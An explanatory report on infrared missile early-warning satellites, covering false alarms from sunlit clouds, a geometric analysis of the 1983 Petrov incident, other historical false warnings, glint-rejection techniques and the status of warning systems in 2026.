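
American scientists argued about sunlit clouds before any warning satellite worked. According to *The Promise of MIDAS*, a history on the spaceflight website Drew Ex Machina, many skeptics accepted that an infrared sensor could detect a missile's plume in theory but expected the complicated background of the warm Earth to overwhelm it in practice. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission records that review committees worried in particular that sunlight reflected from clouds would cause false alarms. The historian Richelson (2013) recounts in *Space-Based Early Warning* that a panel of the president's science advisers concluded in March 1959 that building the MIDAS warning satellites was not yet justified.

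Measurements from orbit could have settled the matter, but they were slow to arrive:

- MIDAS 2, launched in May 1960, tumbled out of control and recorded 30 minutes of infrared data.
- Discoverer 19 and 21, which carried instruments to measure the background, went up in December 1960 and February 1961. The first leaked the gas it needed to stay steady, though its data were described as 90 percent usable. The second lost power on its ninth orbit.
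- MIDAS 3 lost power in July 1961 after five orbits.
- MIDAS 4 lasted a week in October 1961.
- MIDAS 5 suffered a power failure on its sixth orbit in April 1962.

Drew Ex Machina reports that MIDAS 4 apparently detected a Titan missile 90 seconds after lift-off, but according to the official history, the first four satellites detected nothing. The launch was at night, so it would not have tested the sensor against sunlit clouds.

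By then the reviewers had other objections too. In the autumn of 1961 McNamara asked a group under Jack Ruina, head of the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, to study the program. NORAD (1962) summarised the group's conclusions without mentioning clouds. The group thought MIDAS could probably, but not certainly, work against liquid-fuel rockets, and doubted that it would work against solid-fuel missiles in the next few years, if ever. It also thought the design was so complicated that it would probably be too unreliable to deploy, but that a simpler version could probably detect a mass attack.

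On 6 August 1962 McNamara ordered the Air Force to drop its plans to deploy MIDAS. A week later General Bernard Schriever, head of the Air Force's weapons development organisation, objected in a letter to the Air Force secretary. Schriever (1962), in *DOD Program Change (4.4.040) on MIDAS (239A)*, wrote that the fear of sunlit clouds rested mostly on theoretical extrapolation from limited data from U-2 aircraft. He argued that the Discoverer and MIDAS flights had since shown that clutter was rare, "except, perhaps, for a very small area in the direct azimuth of the sun." The latest MIDAS flight had found none.

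Schriever was right that measurements from orbit were better evidence than extrapolation from aircraft data. But he was defending a program under his own command, and the latest MIDAS flight had lost power on its sixth orbit. A few days of data can show that clutter is usually low, but they provide little evidence about an alignment that might occur over a particular missile field for a few minutes a year.

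For a sensor looking well away from the vertical, the mirror condition can hold only on the side towards the sun. Schriever's letter does not explain what caused the clutter in that direction. It could have been specular reflection from clouds, reflection from the sea or direct sunlight scattering inside the telescope.

He also reported that radiation from Atlas and Titan I missiles was at least ten times the sensors' design sensitivity, and radiation from the Titan II at least three times. The sensors could therefore register the plumes, but this does not resolve the reviewers' worry, since a bright cloud could exceed the same sensitivity.

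The satellite launched in May 1963 largely settled whether missile launches could be detected from space. In 47 days of operation it detected both Minuteman and Polaris missiles, which use solid fuel, and so answered one of the Ruina group's main doubts. In 1966 at least one further test satellite detected a Soviet submarine missile, the SS-N-6, whose plume Richelson describes as extraordinarily dim. These detections are weaker evidence about false alarms. The 1963 satellite operated for only part of one spring and summer, and the places where a satellite can observe a glint shift with the seasons.

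### Telling a glint from a plume

The spectrum should be the clearest way to tell them apart, because a cloud reflects sunlight across a wide range of wavelengths, minus what the air and ice absorb, and not just in the bands where a missile plume emits. A sensor that compares two bands can test for this, but a single-band sensor records only that a spot is bright. Richelson notes that the DSP model first launched in 1989 could detect infrared in two parts of the spectrum, though the benefit he mentions is resistance to jamming.

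Comparing the two bands is less reliable when the signal saturates the detector, because the true ratio between them is lost. Some of DSCOVR's glints were bright enough to cause this. Many solid-fuel plumes also contain glowing aluminium particles, which make the plumes' spectrum less distinctive. The sensor also has to record both bands at nearly the same moment. DSCOVR's glints looked blue or red only because the camera recorded the different colours minutes apart.

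Motion is an uncertain way to tell a reflection from a missile, because the point where a cloud reflects the sun can move much faster than the cloud. Beneath a geostationary satellite, that point moves about 13 kilometres a minute as the sun crosses the sky. In a broad sheet of level crystals, the glint would shift by about two kilometres between DSP sweeps, enough to enter a new detector square each time. Its speed would stay nearly constant, unlike a missile's, but a crew would need several sweeps to establish that. In broken cloud, the glint could disappear in one place and appear in another, which could look like a second launch. A missile climbing almost straight towards the satellite may also show little sideways motion at first.

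How long a glint lasts depends on how level the crystals are. The sun moves by its own width in about two minutes, so perfectly level crystals in a still cloud would shine at a geostationary satellite for roughly that long. An intercontinental missile burns for a similar time after detection, two to four minutes. With the wider spread of crystal tilts that Várnai and colleagues measured, the glint could last 15 to 25 minutes, far longer than any missile's engines burn, unless the cloud drifted or broke up first. But a crew cannot know at the start how long a spot will last, and if they waited to see whether it outlasted a missile's engines, the boost phase of a real attack would be over.

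## What caused the Soviet false alarm of September 1983, and how do other false warnings compare?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the computer at Serpukhov-15, the ground station southwest of Moscow that received data from the Oko satellites, falsely reported an American missile launch. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer. A Soviet commission reportedly blamed software that mishandled difficult lighting. In 2000, outside analysts proposed the better-known explanation that clouds had reflected sunlight like mirrors, but the alignment they described does not match the sun's position at the time.

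There is virtually no documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents, according to Podvig, so nearly everything outsiders know about the night of the false alarm comes from interviews with Petrov and later Russian accounts.

### The alarm, step by step

Podvig's 2025 account is the most careful one. It relies mainly on the journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed Petrov, and it gives this sequence:

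1. A computer algorithm classified a signal from one of the satellites as a missile launch.
2. A few minutes later it reported several more launches, enough to raise the warning to "missile attack." Forden and colleagues put the total at five.
3. The system automatically sent the alarm to the command center of the early-warning army, and apparently all the way up to the General Staff.
4. Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction.
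5. Operators looked at the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch.
6. Petrov told the army command center that he judged the alarm to be false.

Other accounts differ on the last step. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) likewise says he broke protocol by waiting for evidence instead of alerting them. Podvig's version is more plausible because the alarm seems to have reached Petrov's superiors without his help. Petrov recalled them calling him for more information about it, so he could hardly have withheld it from them.

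The sources also disagree on the number of satellites. Forden and colleagues write that nine were in orbit and that Cosmos 1382 was the one watching the United States. Podvig counts seven, and his launch records support his count. A satellite launched in April 1983 failed in August, another launched in July never reached its working orbit, and the system did not have nine satellites in these orbits until June 1987. Cosmos 1382 was in working order.

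With as few as seven satellites, more than one could observe the missile fields for most of the day. If a second satellite was in position that night, the published accounts do not include what it recorded.

### Petrov's reasons

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the small size of the supposed attack. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told Hoffman, as Shipler (2022) quotes him. His superiors had told him repeatedly that an American attack would be massive. Podvig adds that Petrov thought an attack out of the blue unlikely, even in that tense autumn, and that he knew the system gave false alarms. The military had formally accepted the system for service only nine months earlier.

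Shipler gives another reason: Soviet radar had not detected any missiles. This was much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars would not have detected any by that point even if an attack had been under way. Petrov had about five minutes, and warheads from Montana would not have risen above the border radars' horizon for roughly another ten. The Soviet Union had also built over-the-horizon radars to detect launches early by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere, but according to Podvig they never played a significant role.

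The satellite picture was better evidence, but its value depends on how clearly it would have shown a real plume, which outsiders don't know. According to Shipler, Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and decided it was a false alarm.

Most of Petrov's reasons for judging the alarm false had nothing to do with the signal. He doubted that the United States would attack in this way, and he distrusted the warning system. His reasoning worked partly because the software had reported only a handful of launches. Forden thinks that if it had reported hundreds, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake.

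A small number of missiles can still cause alarm. In 1995 a single rocket worried Russian commanders because one warhead exploding at high altitude could have blinded their radars before a larger attack.

### What the commission found

After the alarm, the Soviet military set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defense. The commission reportedly concluded that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. Podvig takes this finding from articles that Yuri Votintsev, a retired general, published in 1993. In his 2002 history, Podvig writes more specifically that the software could not properly handle reflections of the sun.

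Neither version mentions mirror-like clouds. "Difficult lighting" could mean sunlit cloud, or sunlight entering the telescope at a shallow angle and scattering inside it. The system's designers knew about both dangers, which were one reason they used overlapping satellites.

Petrov believed that investigators tried to make him the scapegoat, blaming human error because they did not want to admit that the system had gone into service too early. His account seems to conflict with a finding that the software was at fault, although investigators may have criticised both Petrov and the software. Forden later wrote on Arms Control Wonk that Petrov was court-martialed, but Forden's earlier paper with Podvig and Postol mentions only an investigation.

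### Testing the cloud-mirror explanation

Forden, Podvig and Postol tried to work out the lighting at the time of the alarm. It came a few days after the autumn equinox, when Cosmos 1382 was reaching the top of its orbit over northern Europe. They wrote that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, a main base for American intercontinental missiles, would have met the sun just as the alarm sounded. Scattered high clouds over Malmstrom, if there were any, could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor like mirrors. As different clouds caught the light in turn, the computer would have counted one launch after another.

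They call this a guess. In support, they note that the Soviet Union added a geostationary satellite the following year, which gave it a second viewing angle. That fits their explanation, but adding the satellite would be a sensible response to any problem with sunlight. It also made the system less vulnerable to losing satellites, which happened often.

The alignment can't be right as they describe it. Two or three days after the equinox, the sun is within about a degree of the plane of the Earth's equator, so its light travels almost parallel to that plane. Malmstrom lies about 4,700 kilometres north of the plane, and a satellite 39,700 kilometres above latitude 55 in northern Europe is about 37,700 kilometres north of it. A line from the satellite to Malmstrom therefore runs steeply south, at nearly 50 degrees to the sun's rays, whatever the time of day. With the lower orbit that Forden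 and colleagues give, the angle is still about 47 degrees.

A cloud can reflect sunlight to a satellite without lying on such a line, so the mirror condition must be checked separately. Level ice crystals meet it only when the sun and the satellite are equally high in the sky, on opposite sides. According to the accounts, the alarm came shortly after midnight in Moscow, and the calculation below uses 00:15. Moscow's clocks were three or four hours ahead of Greenwich, depending on whether summer time was still in force, so the table gives both cases. It places the satellite 12 degrees above the horizon, the greatest height from which, by Podvig's calculation, it could view a missile against black space.

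| | Moscow 4 hours ahead | Moscow 3 hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Solar time at Malmstrom | About 1 p.m. | About 2 p.m. |
| Height of the sun | 40° | 35° |
| Direction of the sun | South, slightly west | Southwest |
| Height of the satellite | 12° at most | 12° at most |
| Smallest possible glint angle | 28° | 23° |

The sun and the Soviet satellite were on roughly opposite sides of the sky, as a reflection requires, but the sun was much too high. The glints that DSCOVR recorded from ice clouds faded within two or three degrees of the mirror direction, and the Soviet satellite was at least 23 degrees away from it. Ice crystals would have had to tilt by at least 11 degrees to reflect sunlight to the satellite, but they typically tilt by only about one.

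The explanation still fails if the place or time is changed. The sun was more than 25 degrees high over every other Minuteman field too. At Malmstrom it would have been low enough near sunset, about five hours after the alarm. But the sun sets due west near the equinox, so the satellite would have had to be in the east, and a satellite over northern Europe is in the northeast as seen from Montana.

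Level crystals could have reflected sunlight to Cosmos 1382 from a point more than 1,000 kilometres from Malmstrom, in the satellite's direction. The glint might have been within the sensor's view, but the software would have had to mistake it for a launch from a missile field. Outsiders don't know how precisely the software located signals.

Sunlit clouds near Malmstrom could still have caused the alarm through ordinary scattering. Sunlight had to change direction by only about 35 to 50 degrees to reach the satellite, and cloud particles scatter more light at these angles than back towards the sun, so the clouds would have looked brighter than usual. But this scattering brightens a whole field of cloud instead of producing one intense spot, so the software would also have had to pick out separate cloud tops and treat them as launches.

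Forden's 2008 article offers evidence that a real warning sensor records something similar. A SBIRS image from November 2006 shows clouds near the edge of the Earth, almost in line with the sun and the satellite. These clouds are considerably brighter than those in a SBIRS image taken at local noon in June 2008. Forden suggests that a storm front moving along the edge of the Earth could bring one thunderhead after another into the light and imitate a series of launches, which would match what Petrov's computer reported. But the alarm came an hour or two after noon at Malmstrom, when the sun was high, so the conditions were closer to those in the duller image.

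The best-supported cause is still sunlight that the software could not handle, most likely reflected off clouds. The evidence does not support a mirror-like reflection over Malmstrom at the time and place given in published accounts. Oko sent its raw data to the ground, so Russia may still have the satellite's recordings, but it has not released them.

### How close was it to nuclear war?

Petrov became famous as the man who prevented a nuclear war. *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the Russian research organisation PIR Center, says the story has been popular in Western media since 1993 and brought him international awards in 2006 and 2013. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* concludes that his decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war." The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation writes that he "almost certainly averted a nuclear disaster."

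Podvig thinks the danger is "somewhat exaggerated." Petrov's station was at the bottom of the chain of command, below the command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff. Only the General Staff could start the launch procedure. Podvig finds no evidence that any of the three was about to treat the alarm as real. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and officers knew the system was unreliable.

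Even if Soviet leaders had believed the alarm, the procedure Podvig describes would have stopped at the preliminary command, because no nuclear explosions would have followed. One Soviet insider told him that the leaders might still have held back after a single explosion, assuming it was an accident.

Earlier incidents support him on how officers behaved. In 1978 a false report of a Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff, which did not activate the launch procedure. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about 30 command centers of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated the land-based missiles. Only one obeyed, because the others recognised the order as a mistake.

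Bruce Blair disputed the claim that Soviet leaders would have waited for explosions before retaliating. If Blair was right, a false alarm that they believed could have led to a launch within minutes.

The preliminary command also carried risks. Podvig writes that the threshold for sending it was "not prohibitively high" because it was not a launch order. But it would have authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch by itself if it confirmed nuclear explosions and established that the leadership and the General Staff's command post were gone. Sending the command by mistake would have removed one safeguard in a year when Soviet leaders already feared that a NATO exercise planned for the autumn might be cover for an invasion.

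Podvig's argument about that night is more convincing. A launch would have required several command centers to accept five missiles as a real attack and then act without the confirmation their procedure called for. Petrov still made their task easier, because his report reached them within minutes and was correct. It is harder to know what they would have done if he had confirmed the attack, and the people who could have said left almost nothing in writing.

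### Other false warnings, sorted by cause

The alarm of 1983 is unusual among the well-known false warnings because a satellite sensor started it. The closest parallel is from 5 October 1960, when the new American warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon and reported them as missiles. In both cases, a new system misclassified a natural signal that its designers had not prepared it for. The moon is easier to rule out than reflected sunlight because its radar echo takes about two and a half seconds to return, compared with a few hundredths of a second for an echo from a missile within range. A radar that can measure the full delay can therefore reject the moon with a simple rule.

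Several other alarms began with data that imitated an attack. On 13 January 1978, while showing the system to a visiting party official, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The simulated Chinese attack went out to every higher command center as real. The early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. In March 1979 Soviet computers processed calibration data, the trajectory of an American missile, as a real flight.

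The United States made a similar mistake on 9 November 1979, when a training tape simulating a massive Soviet attack ended up in the computer that ran the live warning system. According to Forden, missile crews received a preliminary warning, at least ten fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the raw data from the DSP satellites and the warning radars. Neither showed an attack, so the officers cancelled the alert.

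The Defense Department then built a separate facility for training, so that nobody could load a tape into the live computer again. Seven months after the first alarm, on 3 June 1980, a single faulty computer chip caused another. Displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts showed different numbers. Bomber crews still boarded their aircraft. Officers again checked the raw data and found no launches.

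According to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received one of these warnings by telephone at 3 a.m. The secretary of defense advised Carter to be prepared for another false alert, but expected "human safeguards" to prevent a crisis.

Unlike the other cases, the Norwegian false alarm of 25 January 1995 involved a real rocket. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a Black Brant XII to study the northern lights, and the Russian radar near Olenegorsk detected it correctly. Forden and colleagues found that it resembled an American Trident missile. A burnt-out stage trailed it at about the distance and speed of a Trident's discarded first stage, and the rocket dropped its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's. It was flying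 away from Russia, but across the route that missiles from the main Minuteman fields would take to Moscow, where a warhead could have blinded the radars.

Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar operators. Forden wrote that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack, and President Boris Yeltsin claimed the next day that he had used his command terminal, the "nuclear suitcase." Podvig doubts Yeltsin's claim because no knowledgeable and disinterested source confirms that the terminals were active that day, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after. Russia's satellites could also confirm that no missiles were rising from the American missile fields.

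| Cause | False warnings | Could a better image classifier have prevented them? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural signal taken for missiles | Moon echoes, US radar, 1960 | No; a rule about echo delay could have |
| | Sunlight, Soviet satellite, 1983 | Possibly |
| Harmless rocket taken for an attack | Norwegian research rocket, 1995 | No; the rocket was real |
| Training or calibration data treated as real | Soviet Union, 1978 and March 1979; United States, November 1979 | No |
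| Faulty hardware | US computer chip, 1980 | No |

Of these alarms, only the one in 1983 depended on sorting what a sensor recorded into categories such as launch and reflection, which is what image classifier software does. Better software might have helped, because the operators looked at the satellite's picture and did not find a launch in it. The information needed to reject the alarm may therefore have been available in a form the algorithm did not use. But the algorithm was already an automatic classifier, and it failed in lighting its designers had not allowed for. A replacement would have helped only if it could handle that lighting or detect that it was unfamiliar.

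For the alarms caused by data from training exercises, a more accurate classifier might have rated an attack as more likely, since instructors design such data to resemble one. Checking where the data came from is the useful safeguard in those cases. In 1980 the faulty chip produced numbers that did not come from any sensor, so a classifier working on satellite images would not have received them. In 1995 the radar operators lacked a message from Norway about the rocket. A classifier could in principle have compared the rocket's track with a Trident's, but the two looked alike in the radar's coarse picture.

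Satellite data helped end both American alarms, because officers could compare the displays with what the sensors had recorded. That check works only if the satellites don't report launches when there are none. If a DSP satellite had reported a glint over the Soviet missile fields as a launch on the morning of the training tape, its data would have seemed to confirm the attack.

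## How do warning systems reject false signals without machine learning?

A conventional warning system runs bright spots through a series of fixed tests before a crew reports any of them as a launch. The early tests cover the whole picture and take almost no time. The later ones take seconds or minutes, so the system applies them only to the few spots that remain. Forden and colleagues' 2000 account of DSP is still the best public description of the early steps. For newer satellites, outsiders can only assume that militaries use methods common in civilian radar and infrared work.

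### Background and threshold

A sunlit bank of cloud is bright across many kilometres, while a plume fills only a small part of the picture. Subtracting the slowly varying background therefore removes most ordinary cloud, except at its edges. DSP does this during the sweep, with no noticeable delay. A small glint gets through because its edges are as sharp as a plume's.

DSP's preset threshold comes next, but one value can't suit the whole Earth. If it is low enough to catch a faint missile over a dark sea, it also lets through many cloud edges elsewhere. Radar engineers deal with the same problem by adapting the threshold to local clutter, a method called constant false-alarm rate detection. The processor measures the average brightness μ and the typical fluctuation σ in a ring around each square of the picture. It reports the square only if its brightness exceeds:

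threshold = μ + kσ

The number k determines how many false detections get through. If the fluctuations follow a bell curve, k = 5 lets through about one square in 3.5 million. A picture with DSP's coverage and detail has about 120 million squares, so this still produces about 34 false detections every ten seconds. Raising k to 6 cuts this to about one every 85 seconds, but a missile must then stand out 20 percent more.

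Real clutter has more extreme values than a bell curve does, and a glint hundreds of times brighter than its surroundings would exceed the threshold at any practical setting. The adaptive threshold removes much of the ordinary cloud clutter but does little about glints. It also makes the sensor less sensitive where clutter is worst, because broken sunlit cloud raises σ and therefore the threshold, which can hide a faint missile.

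### Movement and acceleration

Random noise rarely appears in nearly the same place several times in a row. If k is 5 and the system requires detections in three successive sweeps, each within ten kilometres of the last, the same bell-curve arithmetic gives about one false track from noise a year. Requiring three detections delays the warning by 20 seconds.

Glints persist, so DSP also checks whether a source moves. Its processing removes most sources that stay in the same square from one sweep to the next, including a glint on a single cloud. A glint that slides across a broad sheet of level crystals passes this test, and several clouds that catch the light in turn may also pass. The test can also delay detection of a missile climbing straight towards the satellite, or reject it altogether.

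Fitting a track to a rocket's acceleration is a stricter test. With three positions x₁, x₂ and x₃, measured at intervals of t seconds, the acceleration is:

a = (x₃ − 2x₂ + x₁) ÷ t²

A detector that covers one kilometre locates a source with a typical error of about 0.3 kilometres. The error in the estimated acceleration is therefore about 7 metres per second squared after three DSP sweeps and about 1.5 metres per second squared after five. After five sweeps, a missile gaining horizontal speed at 20 metres per second squared stands out clearly from a glint moving at constant speed, but 40 seconds have passed and the engines may burn for only another minute or two.

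A fuller version compares the brightness curve, including the trough and the gaps between stages, with stored profiles of known missiles. American crews identify missile types, and Hayes reports that Strategic Command counts a wrong type as a reporting error. But a new missile may not match any stored profile. Space launchers pass the acceleration test because they are real rockets, and a row of separate clouds could pass by chance if they lit up at increasing distances.

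### A second infrared band

A body at the sun's temperature is about five times brighter at 2.7 micrometres than at 4.3. A body at 1,500 kelvin, which is closer to the temperature of rocket exhaust, is only about 2.5 times brighter. The two ratios should differ more in practice, because carbon dioxide in the plume adds light at 4.3 micrometres, while carbon dioxide above a cloud absorbs reflected sunlight at that wavelength.

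A low missile can fail a test of this ratio, because the air above it absorbs its light at 4.3 micrometres too. In a grazing view, the missile has to climb about 20 kilometres higher to appear in the 4.3-micrometre band than in the other band. If it reaches 12.5 kilometres after one minute and its altitude grows with the square of time, it reaches 35 kilometres about 40 seconds later. A cloud never climbs that far, so a spot that stays absent from the 4.3-micrometre band is probably a reflection.

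Sunlight reflected from an object in space would reach a sensor more easily than sunlight reflected from within the atmosphere, because no air lies above the object to absorb it. Strategic Command counts known satellites as part of the background that crews must distinguish from launches, and a catalogue of orbits can account for most of these satellites.

### Masking the places where glint is likely

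A system can calculate the glint angle everywhere in the picture from the time and the satellite's position. It can then ignore detections close to the mirror direction, or require more evidence for them. With the sun nearly overhead, a three-degree mask for a geostationary satellite is a circle about 300 kilometres across, less than 0.04 percent of the Earth's surface in view. The circle moves as the sun crosses the sky, covering a place in the middle of its path for roughly 23 minutes.

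That is a small loss of coverage, but an enemy can do the same calculation and launch from inside the circle. Requiring more evidence for detections there is safer than ignoring them.

The geometry is kind to American satellites that watch Russia from geostationary orbit. For level crystals at latitude L, the mirror condition requires the sun and the satellite to stand at the same height e above the horizon:

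sin e = (sin δ + sin δₛ) ÷ (2 sin L)

Here δ and δₛ are the angles of the sun and the satellite north of the equatorial plane, as viewed from the cloud. At 52 degrees north, a latitude typical of Russian missile fields, δₛ is about −7 degrees for a geostationary satellite and δ is never more than 23.4 degrees. The height e is therefore at most about ten degrees, and reaches that only in midsummer. Forden and colleagues note that the United States keeps its DSP satellites mainly over Eurasia, and that a satellite due south of a missile field at 55 degrees north is 27 degrees above the horizon. Crystals over that field can't reflect sunlight to the satellite at any time of year unless they tilt much further from level than usual.

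Such glints are a bigger problem at lower latitudes, including oceans where submarines patrol, and for satellites in other orbits. The mask also doesn't remove sunlight that clouds scatter in the ordinary way, which may have caused the 1983 alarm.

A polarising filter might reduce reflected sunlight without hiding any part of the Earth, much as sunglasses reduce glare at the beach. Reflection can polarise light, while the hot gas in missile exhaust emits mostly unpolarised light. For ice, the effect is strongest when the sun is about 53 degrees from the vertical and almost absent when the sun is overhead. Forden and colleagues wrote in 2000 that nobody had yet tried this for early warning. A joint American and Russian satellite project called RAMOS could have studied it, but the United States cancelled the project in March 1999.

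### A stereo view and radar

In a stereo view, two satellites observe the same place from different angles. A glint reflects sunlight in such a narrow beam that when one satellite detects it, the other normally doesn't. Both may detect ordinary bright cloud, but the two lines of sight give its height, which barely changes. A missile climbs several kilometres between DSP sweeps, so two sweeps may be enough to distinguish it from cloud.

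The main drawback of requiring two satellites to detect a launch is that it takes more satellites. Under Strategic Command's instruction, an area counts as fully covered for regional warning only if two satellites view all of it. The requirement would also miss faint missiles that only one satellite can detect. Real heat sources still pass the check, including jet afterburners, which Hayes says warning sensors do detect. False signals caused by an error in ground software that processes both satellites' data can also pass.

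Radar rejects reflections that fool both satellites, but it takes minutes longer and doesn't cover everything. Strategic Command gives infrared or radar coverage its top rating, green, when it reaches at least 75 percent of a threat area, so up to a quarter of an area rated green may have no coverage. Radar would not reject a harmless rocket on a threatening path, like the Norwegian one in 1995.

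### A glint and a rocket go through the tests

Suppose a rocket launches from a ship in the tropics while a glint of sunlight moves across ice cloud a few hundred kilometres away. A satellite scans both every ten seconds. The rocket's figures in the table are illustrative.

| Time after first detection | Test | Rocket | Glint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Background and threshold | Passes | Passes |
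| 0 seconds | Sun-angle mask | Outside the mask | Inside the mask, so needs more evidence |
| 10 seconds | Movement | 4 km, passes | 2 km, passes |
| 10 seconds | Second satellite | Detects it at a greater height | Detects nothing |
| 20 seconds | Acceleration from three positions | 20 ± 7 m/s² | 0 ± 7 m/s² |
| 40 seconds | Acceleration from five positions | 20 ± 1.5 m/s² | 0 ± 1.5 m/s² |
| About 40 seconds | Second band | Appears | Stays absent or very weak |
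| Several minutes | Radar | Echo, if within coverage | No echo |

With two satellites, the system can reject the glint after about ten seconds. With a single satellite and one band, it needs about 40.

Broken cloud makes the case harder. Suppose the glint jumps between gaps and appears at 0, 4, 10, 18 and 28 kilometres from its starting point. These positions match the rocket's exactly, so the glint passes the acceleration test and the system has to rely on the second band or the second satellite to reject it. If the rocket rises inside the masked circle, the mask casts doubt on a real launch, and the system needs the other tests to confirm it.

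### The Soviet remedy after 1983

The Soviet Union added a second viewing angle by stationing an Oko satellite in geostationary orbit over the Atlantic, almost certainly in 1984. Podvig lists the satellite as Cosmos 1546, launched on 29 March 1984, and writes that it reached its position at 24 degrees west that May. Forden and colleagues also date the first satellite there to 1984 in their account of the Petrov alarm, although they write in their main text that satellites have held this position almost continuously since 1983.

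From Montana, a satellite in that position lay due east, while the Oko satellites at the top of their elongated orbits were in the northeast. The two directions were about 60 degrees apart, too far for one mirror-like reflection to reach both. In *EKS*, a history of Russia's warning satellites, Hendrickx blames the 1983 alarm on the setting sun blinding the satellites. A second viewing angle would also ease that problem.

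The drawback of the new position was that the satellite could not see a missile launched from Malmstrom until it had climbed to about 45 kilometres. By simple geometry, a satellite at 24 degrees west is about seven degrees below the horizon there. The curve of the Earth also hid the clouds at Malmstrom, so they could not cause false alarms. Missile fields farther east were easier to watch.

The new satellite is weak evidence about what caused the alarm, because the Soviet Union had planned to use its position before the alarm occurred. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union registered the position in 1981 and expected to begin using it in 1982. But it had intended such positions for a later generation of satellites, so putting an earlier-generation Oko there in 1984 may still have been a response to the alarm.

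Soviet planners also reserved satellite positions over the Pacific. Forden and colleagues point out that a satellite there could watch the American missile fields from the other side when the sun was close to the Atlantic satellite's line of sight. By 2002 no warning satellite had occupied any of the Pacific positions. The Atlantic position became empty in March 1999, and for almost five hours a day no Russian satellite could detect a launch from the American fields.

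### Warning satellites at the end of 2026

SBIRS is still the main American system. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, it has six satellites in geostationary orbit, and classified satellites in elongated polar orbits carry more infrared sensors. UA.News' *How do missile early-warning systems work* (2026) also includes older DSP satellites in the system.

Its successor, Next-Generation Overhead Persistent Infrared (Next-Gen OPIR), is to have two geostationary and two polar satellites. The first had passed its environmental tests by August 2025, according to Lockheed Martin's *First Next-Gen GEO-Based Missile Warning Satellite Successfully Completes Environmental Testing* (2025). The Space Force had already delayed its launch from late 2025 to at least March 2026. Breaking Defense's *First Next-Gen OPIR missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025) attributes the delay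 to development problems and a launch backlog.

The satellite was due to fly on a Vulcan rocket, but the Space Force suspended its Vulcan missions after a booster fault in February 2026 and moved four launches to SpaceX. Vulcan then failed to reach orbit on a commercial flight on 15 November, as The Vanguard USA's *ULA Vulcan Fails to Reach Orbit, Losing 40 Amazon Satellites* (2026) reports. In mid-October, UA.News described Next-Gen OPIR as still in development, and the first satellite was probably still on the ground a month later.

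The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a Tracking Layer of many smaller satellites in low orbit. A few demonstration satellites are already in orbit, and in April 2024 they were collecting data but had not yet been in position to observe a missile launch, according to Albon (2024), in *Space Development Agency satellites poised to track first missile test*. The first operational batch is to have 28 tracking satellites and 126 that relay data. The agency had launched 84 relay satellites by 10 October 2026, according to Wall (2026), in *SpaceX launches 21 satellites to orbit for the US military*. It had apparently launched none of the 28 tracking satellites. Service is due to start in 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *SDA Launches Fourth Tranche 1 Plane With Northrop Satellites* (2026). The agency ordered another 36 tracking satellites in July, according to Aviation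 Week's *SDA Taps L3Harris, Sierra Space For Additional Tracking Layer Sats* (2026).

Russia launched six Tundra satellites into elongated orbits between 2015 and 2022. They replaced a geostationary system whose telescopes had such a narrow view that global coverage would have taken 12 satellites, by one expert's estimate in RussianSpaceWeb. It is uncertain how many Tundras still work. Podvig checked whether the older Oko satellites were working by watching for the small manoeuvres that kept them in place, since a satellite that stops making them has probably failed. Postol (2022) argues in *A Route to Armageddon* that Russia's space sensors have severe technical shortfalls, though he can judge them only from outside.

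China has infrared warning satellites in geostationary orbit, according to the US Defense Department. Their sensors and false-alarm record are not public.

### What the newer designs change for glint

A staring sensor can record how a spot of light begins. Seen from a geostationary satellite, a glint on a steady cloud brightens over minutes as the sun nears the angle at which the cloud reflects light toward the sensor, while a missile plume appears within seconds and then changes as the rocket climbs. However, a cloud that suddenly drifts into the right position could also produce a glint that appears quickly.

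Glints last much less time when seen from a low orbit. As a satellite 1,000 kilometres up passes overhead, its direction from a cloud changes by about 0.4 degrees a second. A glint spread over four degrees then lasts about ten seconds, far less than an intercontinental missile's burn. But on a broad sheet of crystals, the bright point would move at between five and six kilometres a second, not far below the speed of such a missile when its engines stop. A tracker could reject the bright point because it moves that fast from the start, and at the height of a cloud.

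Low satellites also lack the protection that geostationary ones have over Russia. They pass on every side of a missile field, so one of them will eventually be in the path of sunlight mirrored by an ice cloud. Sensors in elongated polar orbits have the same problem because they look down from the north. A large low-orbit network should therefore record more glints, but it should also more often have a second satellite viewing the same area, which helps reject them.

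Raytheon's sensors for Next-Gen OPIR are expected to be more sensitive and track better than older systems, according to Space War's *Raytheon Hands Over Second Next Gen OPIR Sensor*. A more sensitive sensor also registers fainter reflections, so it reduces false alarms only if the later tests improve too. The exact bands, thresholds and masks are secret, as is the number of glints that reach a crew's screen each year.

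## How reliable must a detector be when real attacks almost never happen?

Outsiders don't know how many false alarms modern warning systems produce, but they can work out how rare false alarms would have to be before an alarm could be believed. That depends mostly on the base rate, meaning how often real attacks happen. If attacks are extremely rare, even a very good detector will produce alarms that are nearly all false.

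### The chance that an alarm is real

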